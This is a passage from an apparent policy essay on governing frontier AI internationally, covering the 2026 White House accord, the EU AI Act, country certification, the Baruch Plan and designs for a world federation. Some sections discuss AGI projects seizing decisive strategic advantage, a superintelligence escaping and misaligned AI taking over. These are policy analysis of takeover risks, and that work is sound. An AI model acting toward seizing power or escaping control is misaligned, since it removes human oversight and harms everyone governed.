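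Safety standards only partly fit this game. Countries give up little by adopting a common scale for accidents. Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the IAEA's scale for nuclear accidents lets countries understand each other quickly in a crisis, without arguing about terms. The new incident channel between Washington and Beijing could use a similar scale, since nobody has said what counts as an incident. AI accidents are harder to classify, though, because one kind of emergency might turn into another, for example if a cyberattack spread to a biology laboratory.

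A strict standard, such as a rule that developers must spend six months on tests, is a form of restraint and needs the same monitoring and enforcement as any other. If following the common test properly lowers China's payoff by 2 units and nobody checks, China gets 3 by testing and 5 by only claiming to have tested.

### American practice as a world standard

A hegemon can spread a standard quickly without a formal agreement, but any flaws in the standard spread with it. For decades, most countries largely accepted the US Federal Aviation Administration's judgement on whether an American airliner was safe. The agency let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the model within a day of the second crash, and the United States was among the last to do so. Europe's regulator carried out its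 own review before letting the plane fly again.

The closest thing to an American standard for frontier AI is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and so does an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and makes sure that problems get fixed.

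The one-page accord has no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. It names no common auditor or testing method, so each of the six companies could pass a quite different audit. The companies have promised to meet regularly and work out shared standards.

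At a meeting on 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also aim to hold a first board review by then.

The government could make the accord stricter or leave it to the industry. In June Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a move away from that approach and towards self-policing. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set up their own safety standards organisation. Democrats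 won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, so a binding law is now more likely, though Trump could veto it.

Self-regulation has worked in at least one dangerous industry. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded an institute to inspect each other's plants, because they feared that one more accident would ruin them all. But a federal regulator backed the institute and could close a plant. American AI companies have the same reason to worry about each other's accidents, though they have no comparable regulator.

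If the accord works, people in other countries will benefit too, since they use the same American models. But the accord gives Chinese developers no reason to follow it.

### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the phrase "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread without a treaty. A company that sells in Europe has to follow European rules there. If making a second version for everyone else would cost more, the company sells the European version worldwide. Once it has paid to comply, it may want other governments to impose the same rules on its local competitors. Many countries have modelled their privacy laws on the EU's.

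A developer has a financial reason to follow European AI rules everywhere if the sales it would lose outside Europe are worth less than the cost of a separate European version. Training a second frontier model just for Europe would be extremely expensive, so rules about how developers train and test their models could protect people far outside the EU. Switching off a feature for European users is cheap, so rules about particular uses are less likely to spread.

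The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, binds companies that offer AI in Europe, wherever they are based, and the Commission can fine them. A code of practice for general-purpose models explains how to meet the law's requirements on transparency, safety and security. Chatham House notes that most major AI companies have agreed to follow the code, but calls it contested, non-binding and vulnerable to geopolitical pressure.

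Chatham House also finds that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI". Many governments that might have copied the EU have turned away from strict regulation, worked through other regional bodies or sought deals with the United States or China. Europe makes few chips and has few frontier developers, so critics accuse it of regulating an industry in which it has little at stake. Governments that want data centres also prefer investment to a comprehensive law. The EU's own commitment has weakened, partly because it fears an American backlash, and France and Germany successfully lobbied for lighter rules on the models behind general-purpose AI.

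This is good evidence that few governments are copying the law, although South Korea's AI act, in force since January 2026, also sorts systems by risk. It is weaker evidence about companies, because a developer that tests a model to satisfy EU regulators will usually sell the same model in Texas and Kenya. The law could therefore influence safety testing abroad more than the number of similar foreign laws suggests, but only if the required tests are demanding, since companies can comply with a weak code with little effort.

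### Standards bodies, safety institutes and the UN

Technical committees write many of the world's standards. In 2023 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how organisations should manage AI risks. American and Chinese experts work on the same ISO and IEC committees. Companies can choose whether to follow the standard unless a law or contract requires them to. A certificate shows only that a company has a process for managing risks, so its latest model could still be dangerous.

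Government safety institutes work on how to test AI models. The United States launched an international network of them in November 2024, with nine other founding members, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, but not China. In their first joint exercise, several institutes tested the same Meta model, partly to learn how small differences in method change the results. This work has to come before any common test, because laboratories that get different results from the same model can't tell whether its developer has passed. The network has no power over developers or its own members.

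The UN contributes a shared account of the evidence. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, summarise research on non-military AI and do not prescribe policy. Neither body can make binding rules, and Chatham House worries that the UN's search for consensus reduces agreements to whatever the most reluctant member will accept.

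A panel without powers can still make cooperation easier. Mengesha cites experiments, designed with climate change in mind, in which a group had to contribute enough to avoid a disaster. When players didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. If the panel could persuade governments that a specific ability in a model marks a dangerous threshold, those governments would have a common point at which to act. Experts currently disagree about where such thresholds lie.

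Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that states still make the decisions in multilateral AI forums, although many companies and campaign groups attend, and that most of their agreements are soft law, meaning commitments without legal force. One exception is a 2024 Council of Europe convention, which binds the states that ratify it but covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than tests for frontier models. Participation is also uneven. In 2024, a UN advisory body found that seven countries belonged to all seven of the prominent non-UN AI initiatives it examined, while 118 belonged to none.

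### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to enforce safety standards without a world government. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would need laws and a regulator that met minimum standards. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

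Certification could require a country to impose these trade restrictions. Enforcing a rule against another state usually takes collective action, because each state would rather leave enforcement to the others. Under this requirement, a member that stopped enforcing the restrictions would risk losing its own certificate, so states would have to act together to stop enforcing them.

Suppose ten countries trade equally with each other. Meeting the standard costs a country 3 units, and a country outside the scheme loses 1 unit of trade with each member. With two members, an outsider would lose 2 by staying out and 3 by joining, so it stays out. With four members, it would lose 4 by staying out, so it joins, and each new member adds 1 to the loss for countries still outside. Once the group is large enough, it therefore tends to grow, unlike the groups in the earlier example of restraint, which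 tended to shrink because members were tempted to leave.

Trager and colleagues based the idea partly on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short. Banks are wary of countries on the lists. Pakistan was on one of the lists from 2018 to 2022 and passed a series of laws to get off it. Critics of the task force complain that some countries pass the required laws and then hardly use them, and an AI regime could have the same problem.

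The plan would also keep foreign inspectors away from most laboratory secrets, because each country's own regulator would deal with its companies. That makes the plan easier for the United States and China to accept, but a government that wants its companies to win could tell its regulator to be lenient. The plan covers only civilian AI, not the systems that governments build for their militaries and intelligence agencies.

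No international organisation makes trade conditional on AI safety standards. The appeal that Finland and Norway launched in September 2026 asks governments to explore an international institution but contains no trade conditions. The threat of a trade ban would work against a small country, but it would be hard to believe against the United States, because so many goods depend on American AI that a ban might hurt the members more. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group of countries, which would work much better if it included one of the two leading AI countries.

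### Three rival templates

China favours a UN-centred system, a third template that competes with the White House accord and the EU's rules. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, sets out a version of it in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The Chinese scientist Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who doubts that China is racing to superintelligence, led the programme behind the report. The report attributes weak cooperation to fragmented governance and criticises countries that use export controls for strategic advantage. It also points to China's proposals, including one for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

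| | White House accord | EU rules | China's UN-centred proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who settles the details | The companies | EU institutions, with advice from experts and companies | UN members |
| Who has to comply | Nobody by law; six companies have promised to | Companies that offer AI in the EU | Nobody yet |
| Who checks | Company teams and auditors they hire | EU and national regulators | Not settled |
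| Penalty for a breach | Bad publicity | Fines | None so far |

Each template suits its sponsor's strengths. The United States has the leading companies, so it does well when companies write the rules. Europe has hundreds of millions of prosperous customers. China has many partners in the UN General Assembly, where every country has one vote.

China regulates AI much more strictly at home than its international proposals suggest. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes China's binding rules on algorithms and generative AI as mainly intended to control information. The August 2023 rules restrict content that encourages "subversion of state power". Other countries could adopt China's tests for cyberattacks without its censorship only if the two were offered separately.

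A developer could follow more than one template, for instance by giving its American auditor the results of tests it ran for the EU. The conflict is mainly over who sets the rules. The United States rejects UN supervision, and China has little reason to accept rules that six American companies write for themselves. A more dominant United States could spread its own template faster, but in 2026 that template is a promise with no common test. In a world of several powers, at least one of them could introduce stricter rules.

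### One institution or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of other international regimes to compare a single AI institution with several separate ones. A central body would have more political weight, avoid duplicated work, and let poor countries take part without sending diplomats to dozens of meetings. But it would be slow to set up and change, and if it failed there would be nothing to replace it. It would also have to choose between strict rules that few countries accept and loose rules that achieve little. They concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation.

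The Carnegie Endowment expects a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others. Climate policy already works like this, with separate bodies for treaties, science and finance. Carnegie sees three advantages:

- Different institutions can work on different problems at the same time.
- Each can have its own membership, so a small group with the relevant skills can move ahead on one issue while the UN handles another.
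- Governments can make progress without waiting for a treaty.

It also warns that such a system can leave gaps and duplicate work, and that governments may go "forum shopping", taking each issue to whichever body suits them. It cites cyberspace as a cautionary example, because disagreement among the major powers badly split the rules there.

Forum shopping can strengthen rules. In the 1980s the United States and other rich countries wanted stronger patent protection than the UN's intellectual property agency would give them, so they took the issue to trade talks. The resulting 1994 agreement was stricter, and countries could enforce it with trade sanctions. Powerful states usually get the forum they want, so the effect on safety depends on their aims.

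Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Brookings), go further and argue that the patchwork is the best arrangement for AI. They say the technology changes too fast and raises too many different issues for one body. Having several institutions do similar work provides a backup if one fails, and others can learn from them as natural experiments. They compare this with the internet, which has no central governing body, but concede that engineers had to add security to it afterwards, at some cost. This matters a good deal for AI, because there may be no chance to add safeguards after a superintelligence has escaped.

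A patchwork of rules works better if governments accept each other's safeguards. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, calls this principle functional equivalence, meaning that governments compare what rules achieve instead of demanding identical ones. He and his colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine major international bodies. The bodies shared many aims, including algorithmic accountability and data protection, and differed mostly in method, although the researchers had expected to find rival camps.

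Turbov's own example shows how hard equivalence is to judge. For transparency, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on officials to review decisions that involve AI, while ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, wants governments to tell people when AI affects a decision about them. He thinks both approaches let people contest and correct decisions. But someone who learns that an AI refused her a loan may still have no way to challenge the decision. Policy documents also show what governments say they want, which is easier to agree on than what they will pay for. Safety tests would be easier to compare, because two institutes could each examine a model with a deliberately hidden flaw and see whether they found it.

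### When variety helps

Differences between countries' safety standards have saved lives before. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the drug thalidomide in 1957, and it soon went on sale in Britain and many other countries. Frances Kelsey, an American regulator, refused to approve it because she wasn't satisfied with the evidence. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere, but in very few in the United States. Under a single world regulator with West Germany's standards, more American babies would have been harmed.

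The United States benefited because one country's mistake did not harm the others and the results became known. Those conditions hold for many uses of AI, such as medical advice or hiring, but not for a system that can do worldwide damage once any country allows it. Caution like Kelsey's would protect nobody from such a system, so countries would need a common minimum standard and could experiment only above it.

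The effect of having different tests also depends on how many of them a developer must pass. Suppose one country's tests catch 90% of dangerous flaws and another's catch 60%, and that they miss flaws for unrelated reasons. If a model must pass both, only 4% of flaws get through (0.1 × 0.4). If the countries recognise each other's certificates, the developer can take only the easier test, and 40% of flaws then get through in both countries. Mutual recognition is therefore safe only when the weaker test is good enough on its own.

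Shipowners have long made this kind of choice by registering their ships in countries with lax rules, such as Liberia and Panama in the 20th century. In 1978 a Liberian-registered tanker, the *Amoco Cadiz*, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tons of oil. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports, whatever flag they flew, and to detain dangerous ones. Owners could still register wherever they liked, but they gained less from choosing a country with lax rules.

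Governments could test AI models in the countries where people use them, regardless of which country certified the developer. These tests would not cover accidents during training, so a developer could still train its models in the country with the weakest rules. It would have more choice if more countries had enough chips for a frontier training run. Countries that want new data centres also have a reason to keep their rules loose.

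## How a world federation would govern AI, and how one could be created

A world federation could stop developers from moving to the country with the weakest rules, because one law on dangerous AI would apply everywhere. Member states could still set their own rules on most uses of AI.

### The minimum powers

To control frontier AI, a federation would need at least the power to:

- make laws on dangerous AI that bind every member, including those that voted against them
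- license the largest training runs and the data centres capable of them
- inspect those data centres and search for undeclared ones
- run courts that try offenders and hear complaints against the federation itself
- enforce judgments against people and companies as well as states

It would also need its own revenue, because a member that paid the inspectors could stop paying when they became a nuisance.

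A federation differs from an ordinary treaty mainly in having direct power over people and companies. Under the Articles of Confederation, which the American states adopted in 1781, Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax their citizens, and the states paid only a fraction of what it asked for. Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist* that a union that can give orders only to states must go to war with them when they disobey. The constitution of 1787 let the federal government tax citizens and try them in its own courts. Similarly, a world court could jail the head of an AI company for breaking the law without punishing the rest of the country.

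Some famous plans for a "federation" would not meet this standard. In 1795 Immanuel Kant proposed a "pacific federation" of free republics, but it would have had no power like that of a state, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* explains. It would have been closer to a treaty organisation. Kant thought a single world power would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy.

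### An unlicensed training run

Suppose federal law requires a licence for any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. A company has declared a data centre with 50,000 advanced chips and says it uses them to answer customers' questions, but it secretly uses 40,000 of them to train a new model. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run will pass the limit after about 72 days.

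On day 20, an inspector notices that the site's network traffic looks like training. The company's explanation does not convince her, so she gets a warrant from a federal judge. Inspectors enter on day 24, find the run and order the company to stop. By then the run has used only a third of the computing that the law allows without a licence, so the company's lawyers say it has broken no law and would have stopped before reaching the limit. To close this loophole, the law could also make it an offence to start any large run without declaring it. Prosecutors would then not need to prove what the company intended.

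The inspectors seal the chips and the model's files. At the trial, the company can challenge the readings and call its own experts. The court finds the company guilty, fines it, bars it from holding a licence for five years and sends the executive who ordered the run to prison. The company appeals, but the files stay sealed until the appeal is over.

All this assumes that the country's own government lets the inspectors in. If it protects the company instead, the federation can cut off the country's supply of chips, and if that fails, the federation may need force. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas defied a federal court by using soldiers to keep black students out of a school in Little Rock, and President Eisenhower sent about 1,000 paratroopers to escort the students in. A world federation could not send troops into the United States or China like this while they kept their nuclear weapons.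 It would have to rely on people inside the country. If federal law were also part of national law, a president who ignored it would be defying his own judges, and some of his officials might refuse to help.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

The US government proposed an authority of this kind for nuclear energy. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second most senior official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Their expert advisers, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

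The advisers first looked for a way to let each country develop nuclear power while inspectors made sure nobody built a bomb. They decided unanimously that inspection alone would fail. One type of uranium plant would have needed 300 inspectors, who would have had to check on people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want such dreary work, and inspectors could not look for a factory that used a method they had never heard of. Above all, countries free to run dangerous plants would fear each other's and be tempted to cheat first.

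The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could run safer reactors under licence. The authority would do its own research on explosives, so that nobody knew more about the dangers than it did. It would also spread its plants among many countries. If the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no country would be far ahead of the others in building bombs.

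This would have made cheating much easier to spot. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) explains that it is far easier to discover an operation that should not exist than to tell whether a lawful one is breaking the rules. If only the authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is a warning sign, whatever the uranium is for.

The idea works less well for AI because uranium had few other uses in 1946, while AI chips fill ordinary data centres. In the imagined case above, the data centre was legal, and the inspectors had to find out what it was being used for. A federation could get a clearer warning by owning every large group of AI chips and renting out the computing power, but then it would control an essential part of the world economy.

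The plan also depended on the authority supplying countries with "denatured" nuclear fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that no such fuel is possible. An AI authority could make a similar mistake if it licensed a model because of safeguards that users later learned to remove.

### The Baruch Plan

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the UN. Baruch kept the international authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies and added punishments. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for fixed penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants. He suggested that courts could hold individuals responsible, as the Allies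 were then doing at Nuremberg. He also insisted that no great power should be able to use its UN Security Council veto to protect a violator. A country that seized a plant might have a bomb within a year, which he thought left no time for long debates.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a very different plan.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
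|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | The international authority | The international authority | National governments |
| How to deal with violators | Early warning, so that other countries can respond | Swift punishment without a veto | National laws, and a Security Council with a veto |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | In stages, once the authority exists | After the controls are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

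Each government wanted the other to take the first big risk. Baruch's plan began with a survey of the world's uranium, so the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its resources while the United States still had its bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, their uranium and the secrecy of their research, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Gromyko's plan would have made the Americans destroy their bombs first. Governments would have considered how to make sure everyone obeyed the ban only afterwards, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office.

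Small steps can sometimes solve this problem. Suppose two rivals must each give up something worth 100 units. If one hands over everything first, it risks losing 100. If they take turns handing over a tenth at a time, neither is ever more than 10 behind. Countries can hand over bombs and AI chips a few at a time, but they cannot do this with secrets, because once a country has shown where its mines are, or let a rival copy an AI model, it cannot take the information back. An AI agreement could therefore start with chips and leave access to models until later.

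Baruch cared most about removing the veto. Time's *international faces to the sun*, a report on the speech, said that delegates privately called his demand "unrealistic". Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought it was pointless, because punishing a great power would mean war, and the other countries could go to war with or without a Security Council vote. The same is true of any federation whose strongest members keep their armies. Removing the veto would make it easier to act against a company or a small state, but would help much less against the United States or China.

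In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was in effect a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. Stalin was committed to building his own bomb and did not want foreign inspectors. American officials expected to stay ahead for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart beside an automobile. But the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

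This is only one case, and Stalin was an unusually difficult partner. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. But the talks had advantages that talks on AI lack. The two powers had just fought on the same side, and everyone had seen what the new weapon did to Hiroshima. No private company owned the technology, and few businesses depended on it.

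### World law and disarmament

Some people concluded that the world had to control war itself. In 1946 Albert Einstein called for a world government with sole control of offensive weapons. The United World Federalists, founded in 1947, wanted to turn the UN into a federation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, worked out the most detailed plan in *World Peace Through World Law* (1958). They rewrote the UN Charter article by article. Every country would cut its armed forces by a tenth each year for ten years, until it had only police. The UN would have inspectors, courts that could try individuals, and a standing force of 200,000 to 600,000 soldiers. The UN could raise revenue of up to 2% of the world's output. The four most populous countries would each have 30 seats in the General Assembly and the smallest countries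 one each, and no country would have a veto.

Clark and Sohn answered Lippmann's objection by requiring members to give up their armies, because a country without an army cannot defy a world court by force. But this requirement made their federation much harder to join. A government that might let foreigners license its data centres would probably still refuse to give up its army.

The United States and the Soviet Union came close to endorsing the general idea in September 1961, when they agreed on principles for complete disarmament that included a UN peace force. They could not agree on whether inspectors should count the weapons each side kept or only observe the destruction of the rest, and the disarmament never happened.

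### The European Union as a partial test

The European Union is the closest thing to a working federation of states. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models and appoint outside experts to help. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

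The EU therefore has courts and can make laws and punish companies, but it lacks some of a federation's minimum powers. A developer must notify the Commission about its largest models but does not need a licence to train them. The law does not cover military AI or national security. The law lets the Commission fine companies but not imprison their executives. In the imagined case, the Commission could have done little until the company put its new model on the market.

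The EU can sometimes make its members obey. In 2021 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for ignoring a ruling about its judges. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the fines from Poland's EU funds. This worked because Poland received far more from the EU than it paid in. The United States would probably be the largest contributor to a world federation, so it could respond to such a penalty by paying less. A federation that controlled the supply of chips or the best AI models could withhold those as well as money.

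European countries were also unusually easy to unite. They were democracies that traded heavily with each other, and most of them relied on the United States for defence. None of them leads in frontier AI, so the Commission mainly regulates foreign companies. A world federation would have to persuade the United States and China to let it regulate their own companies.

Voting would be another problem. Most EU laws need the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. India and China have about 35% of the world's people, so if a world federation used the same rule, they could block almost any law with a few small allies. The United States, with about 4%, could easily lose a vote on how to regulate its own companies.

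### Two theories of a world state

The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) that the world will unite whether or not anyone plans it. In his account, people and states fight because they want others to recognise them as equals. As weapons become more destructive, even a great power can no longer safely ignore weaker ones that feel humiliated. States gradually learn to respect each other's borders, then to defend each other, and finally to give a common authority control over the use of force. He thought this might take one or two hundred years.

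Wendt's theory explains why a world state might last, since its members would have the recognition they wanted. It is much less convincing as a prediction that one will form, because a war or an AI disaster could interrupt the process at any time. It is also little help with AI, which many people expect to become dangerous within decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Wendt as something of an outlier, since hardly anyone in current debates favours a world government with the coercive powers of a national one.

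Daniel Deudney, another political scientist, is more concerned with design. In *Bounding Power* (2007) he argues that people need a common government over any area in which they can easily destroy each other. Gunpowder made that area as large as a country, and nuclear weapons made it the whole world. But he thinks a world government with all the weapons would be as dangerous as no world government. He prefers institutions in which states bind each other and no one can act alone.

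His main example is the United States between the constitution of 1787 and the Civil War. The states kept their own militias, and the federal army was small, so neither could easily overpower the other. An AI authority could follow the same principle by requiring several governments to approve each large training run. The American example is clearly flawed, though, because the union could not settle its dispute over slavery peacefully, and the resulting war killed more than 600,000 soldiers.

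### An international monopoly on advanced AI

States could also create a single federal power without the rest of a federation, by giving one international body the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this with agreements that let every country develop AI up to a limit. They find no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful weapon that had no substitute. The great powers banned biological weapons in the 1970s, but they already had nuclear weapons as a substitute, and the ban had no system of inspection.

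Limits could also make a race closer, because rivals can catch up if the leader has to stop at a fixed level. Several states are then equally tempted to cheat. A monopoly avoids this by getting far ahead of everyone else. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States and the EU might be able to pool enough resources to make other powers give up competing. The monopoly might also have to control the supply of advanced chips.

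One state could take over the monopoly, or the monopoly could itself seize power. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention two safeguards against this. Each major power could hold a digital key, so that no training run could start without the consent of all of them. The monopoly could also put its data centres where any major power could destroy them. They add that an international body might have no army to threaten anyone with, but this is less reassuring if its AI can design weapons or break into other countries' computers.

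Many advocates of a joint AI project point to CERN, the European physics laboratory founded in 1954, where scientists from rival countries have worked together for decades. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, may be a better comparison because the United States, China, Russia and the EU are building it together. They signed the agreement in 2006 and hoped to start up the reactor about ten years later, but the schedule announced in 2024 put the start of research in 2034. If a joint AI project had no competitors, delays like that would be tolerable or even welcome, but otherwise its competitors would overtake it.

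### When the first AGI project becomes a government

A joint project might become a world government without anyone intending it. Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (January 2026) explains how this could happen to the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The argument assumes that people can learn to make such an AI do what they want. Somebody then has to decide which instructions it follows, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If AGI quickly improves itself into superintelligence, the board could gain a decisive strategic advantage. It might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed or prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. Nobody could force the board to share its power, though it could still choose to, for example by publishing the model.

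Forethought thinks an AI project is more likely to become a world government if AI improves very fast, keeps improving for a long time and does not need much help from outside the project. A project run by a company is the least likely to become one, because the company's government can see what it is doing and take it over. A single government is harder to stop, though other countries could threaten war or withhold parts for making chips until it shared the technology. A group of governments would be even harder to stop, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would have fewer enemies outside the group.

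If the first project might end up ruling the world, Forethought argues, its design should take that into account. The note makes several recommendations:

- **A government should lead the project.** Corporate boards are not designed to hold political power, and a chief executive could become a dictator.
- **Several governments should share control.** If one became authoritarian, the others could resist it.
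- **The members should be democracies.** The United States would probably reject a project in which every country had a say, and might then build AGI alone.
- **The first arrangement should be temporary.** Members should agree in advance to renegotiate it after a fixed number of years, when they would have AI to help them design something better.
- **Each country should have a fixed share of the votes, roughly in line with its population.**
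- **Countries outside the project should receive large benefits and believable promises that it will respect their sovereignty.** Otherwise they might steal the model, cut corners on safety to catch up or attack the project.

Each country's share of the votes has to be fixed because AGI could make it easy to create new citizens, including digital ones. Suppose country A has 100 million people and country B has 50 million. If everyone has a vote and B creates 450 million digital citizens, B goes from half as many votes as A to five times as many. Fixed shares prevent this, but they become less fair over time if one country really does grow faster. Giving every country one vote would be unfair from the start, because a country of 3.4 million people would have 100 times as much influence per person as the United States.

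The precedent for a temporary arrangement is Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites. Its members signed an interim agreement in 1964 that gave the American company Comsat about 61% of the votes. In 1973 they replaced it with a permanent agreement that limited any member to 40% of the votes. It is encouraging that the United States gave up its majority, but other countries could have built their own satellites if it had refused. A government that controlled the only superintelligence would have much less reason to keep a promise to renegotiate.

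The case for limiting membership to democracies is the most controversial. Forethought compares the number of people with a say in each arrangement. Moving from one dictator to a group of democracies with 100 million people multiplies that number by 100 million, while including all eight billion people multiplies it by only another 80. That last step would still give a vote to 7.9 billion people who would otherwise be ruled by foreigners, though the ratio makes it look small. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. That is a reason to worry about how a world democracy would vote, though survey opinions may be a poor guide to how governments would behave.

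Leaving China out would also make the race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can be careful only if the runner-up is not desperate to overtake it, and few things would make China more desperate than a rival project that might become a world government. Promises to respect China's sovereignty would not help much if nobody could enforce them later. A key that let China block training runs would be more convincing, but Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power.

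Forethought calls the note work in progress on a subject it does not currently plan to pursue, and holds its conclusions weakly. It argues only that the possibility of an accidental world government makes these features more desirable, not that they are best overall. It also lists other possible futures, in which progress is slow enough for competitors to catch up, governments coordinate sensibly, or misaligned AI takes over.

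### The problem of creation

An objection to all these plans is that a federation able to control the United States and China would need the consent of both, and two governments that trusted each other that much could probably just agree to be careful with AI. Jean-Jacques Rousseau had a similar doubt in 1756 about a plan to unite the rulers of Europe. He thought the plan was perfectly rational and expected the union to last if it ever began, but he wrote that "No Federation could ever be established except by a revolution", which might do more harm than the wars it prevented.

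The objection is strong, but it doesn't account for the difference between agreeing once and continuing to agree. Suppose the United States and China sign a treaty that either can leave, and each year there is a 5% chance in each country that a new leader decides to leave. The treaty would have only about a 13% chance of lasting 20 years. A federation could make leaving much harder, so a brief period of trust could have a lasting effect, though this would also make governments more reluctant to join. A federation could also inspect data centres in other countries. If dangerous AI became cheap to build, someone would need to do this in fifty other states, even if the United States and China trusted each other completely.

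A crisis might create enough support for a world federation. Zaidi and Dafoe found that radical proposals won serious support in 1946 because the bomb frightened people and the war had discredited ordinary politics. An AI accident that killed thousands of people could have a similar effect. But the support in 1946 was shallow, and the Baruch Plan failed within a year and a half of Hiroshima. A crisis can also make governments more secretive and more eager to have the new weapon themselves. The first serious accident might also leave no time to design an institution, so governments could draft one in advance. The Acheson-Lilienthal advisers drafted theirs in a few months.

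States could also hand over power gradually. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries created a common authority for coal and steel, the main materials of war. It could tax and fine companies. Over the following decades its members gave European institutions power over trade, competition and much else, often because the earlier steps had worked. For AI, the United States and China might begin with the incident channel they agreed on in September, then share safety tests, inspect each other's largest training runs and eventually license them together. States would probably give up control of military AI last, as the French parliament's rejection of a common European army in 1954 suggests. Gradual transfer may also be too slow for AI, since the EU's AI law came 73 years after the coal and steel treaty.

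A narrow mandate would make the first step easier, because a government might let a world authority license a few dozen enormous training runs while refusing to let it regulate hospitals or weapons. But as training became cheaper, the authority would have to lower the size at which a run needs a license, and so license many more companies. If the members let it do so on its own, they would not know when they joined how much power they were giving away. They could instead require a vote on each change, but the United States and China would each insist on enough votes to block one. Either could then stop the authority from tightening the rules just when its own companies were about to break them.

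## Whether AI will produce one dominant power, and whether to seek that outcome

A federation needs the consent of the states it governs, but a country that got far enough ahead in AI might not need it, because it would have a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. Some American writers want the United States to seek that advantage and then set the rules for AI. Their plan works only if a lead in AI can grow into dominance before others catch up.

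### How a lead could grow

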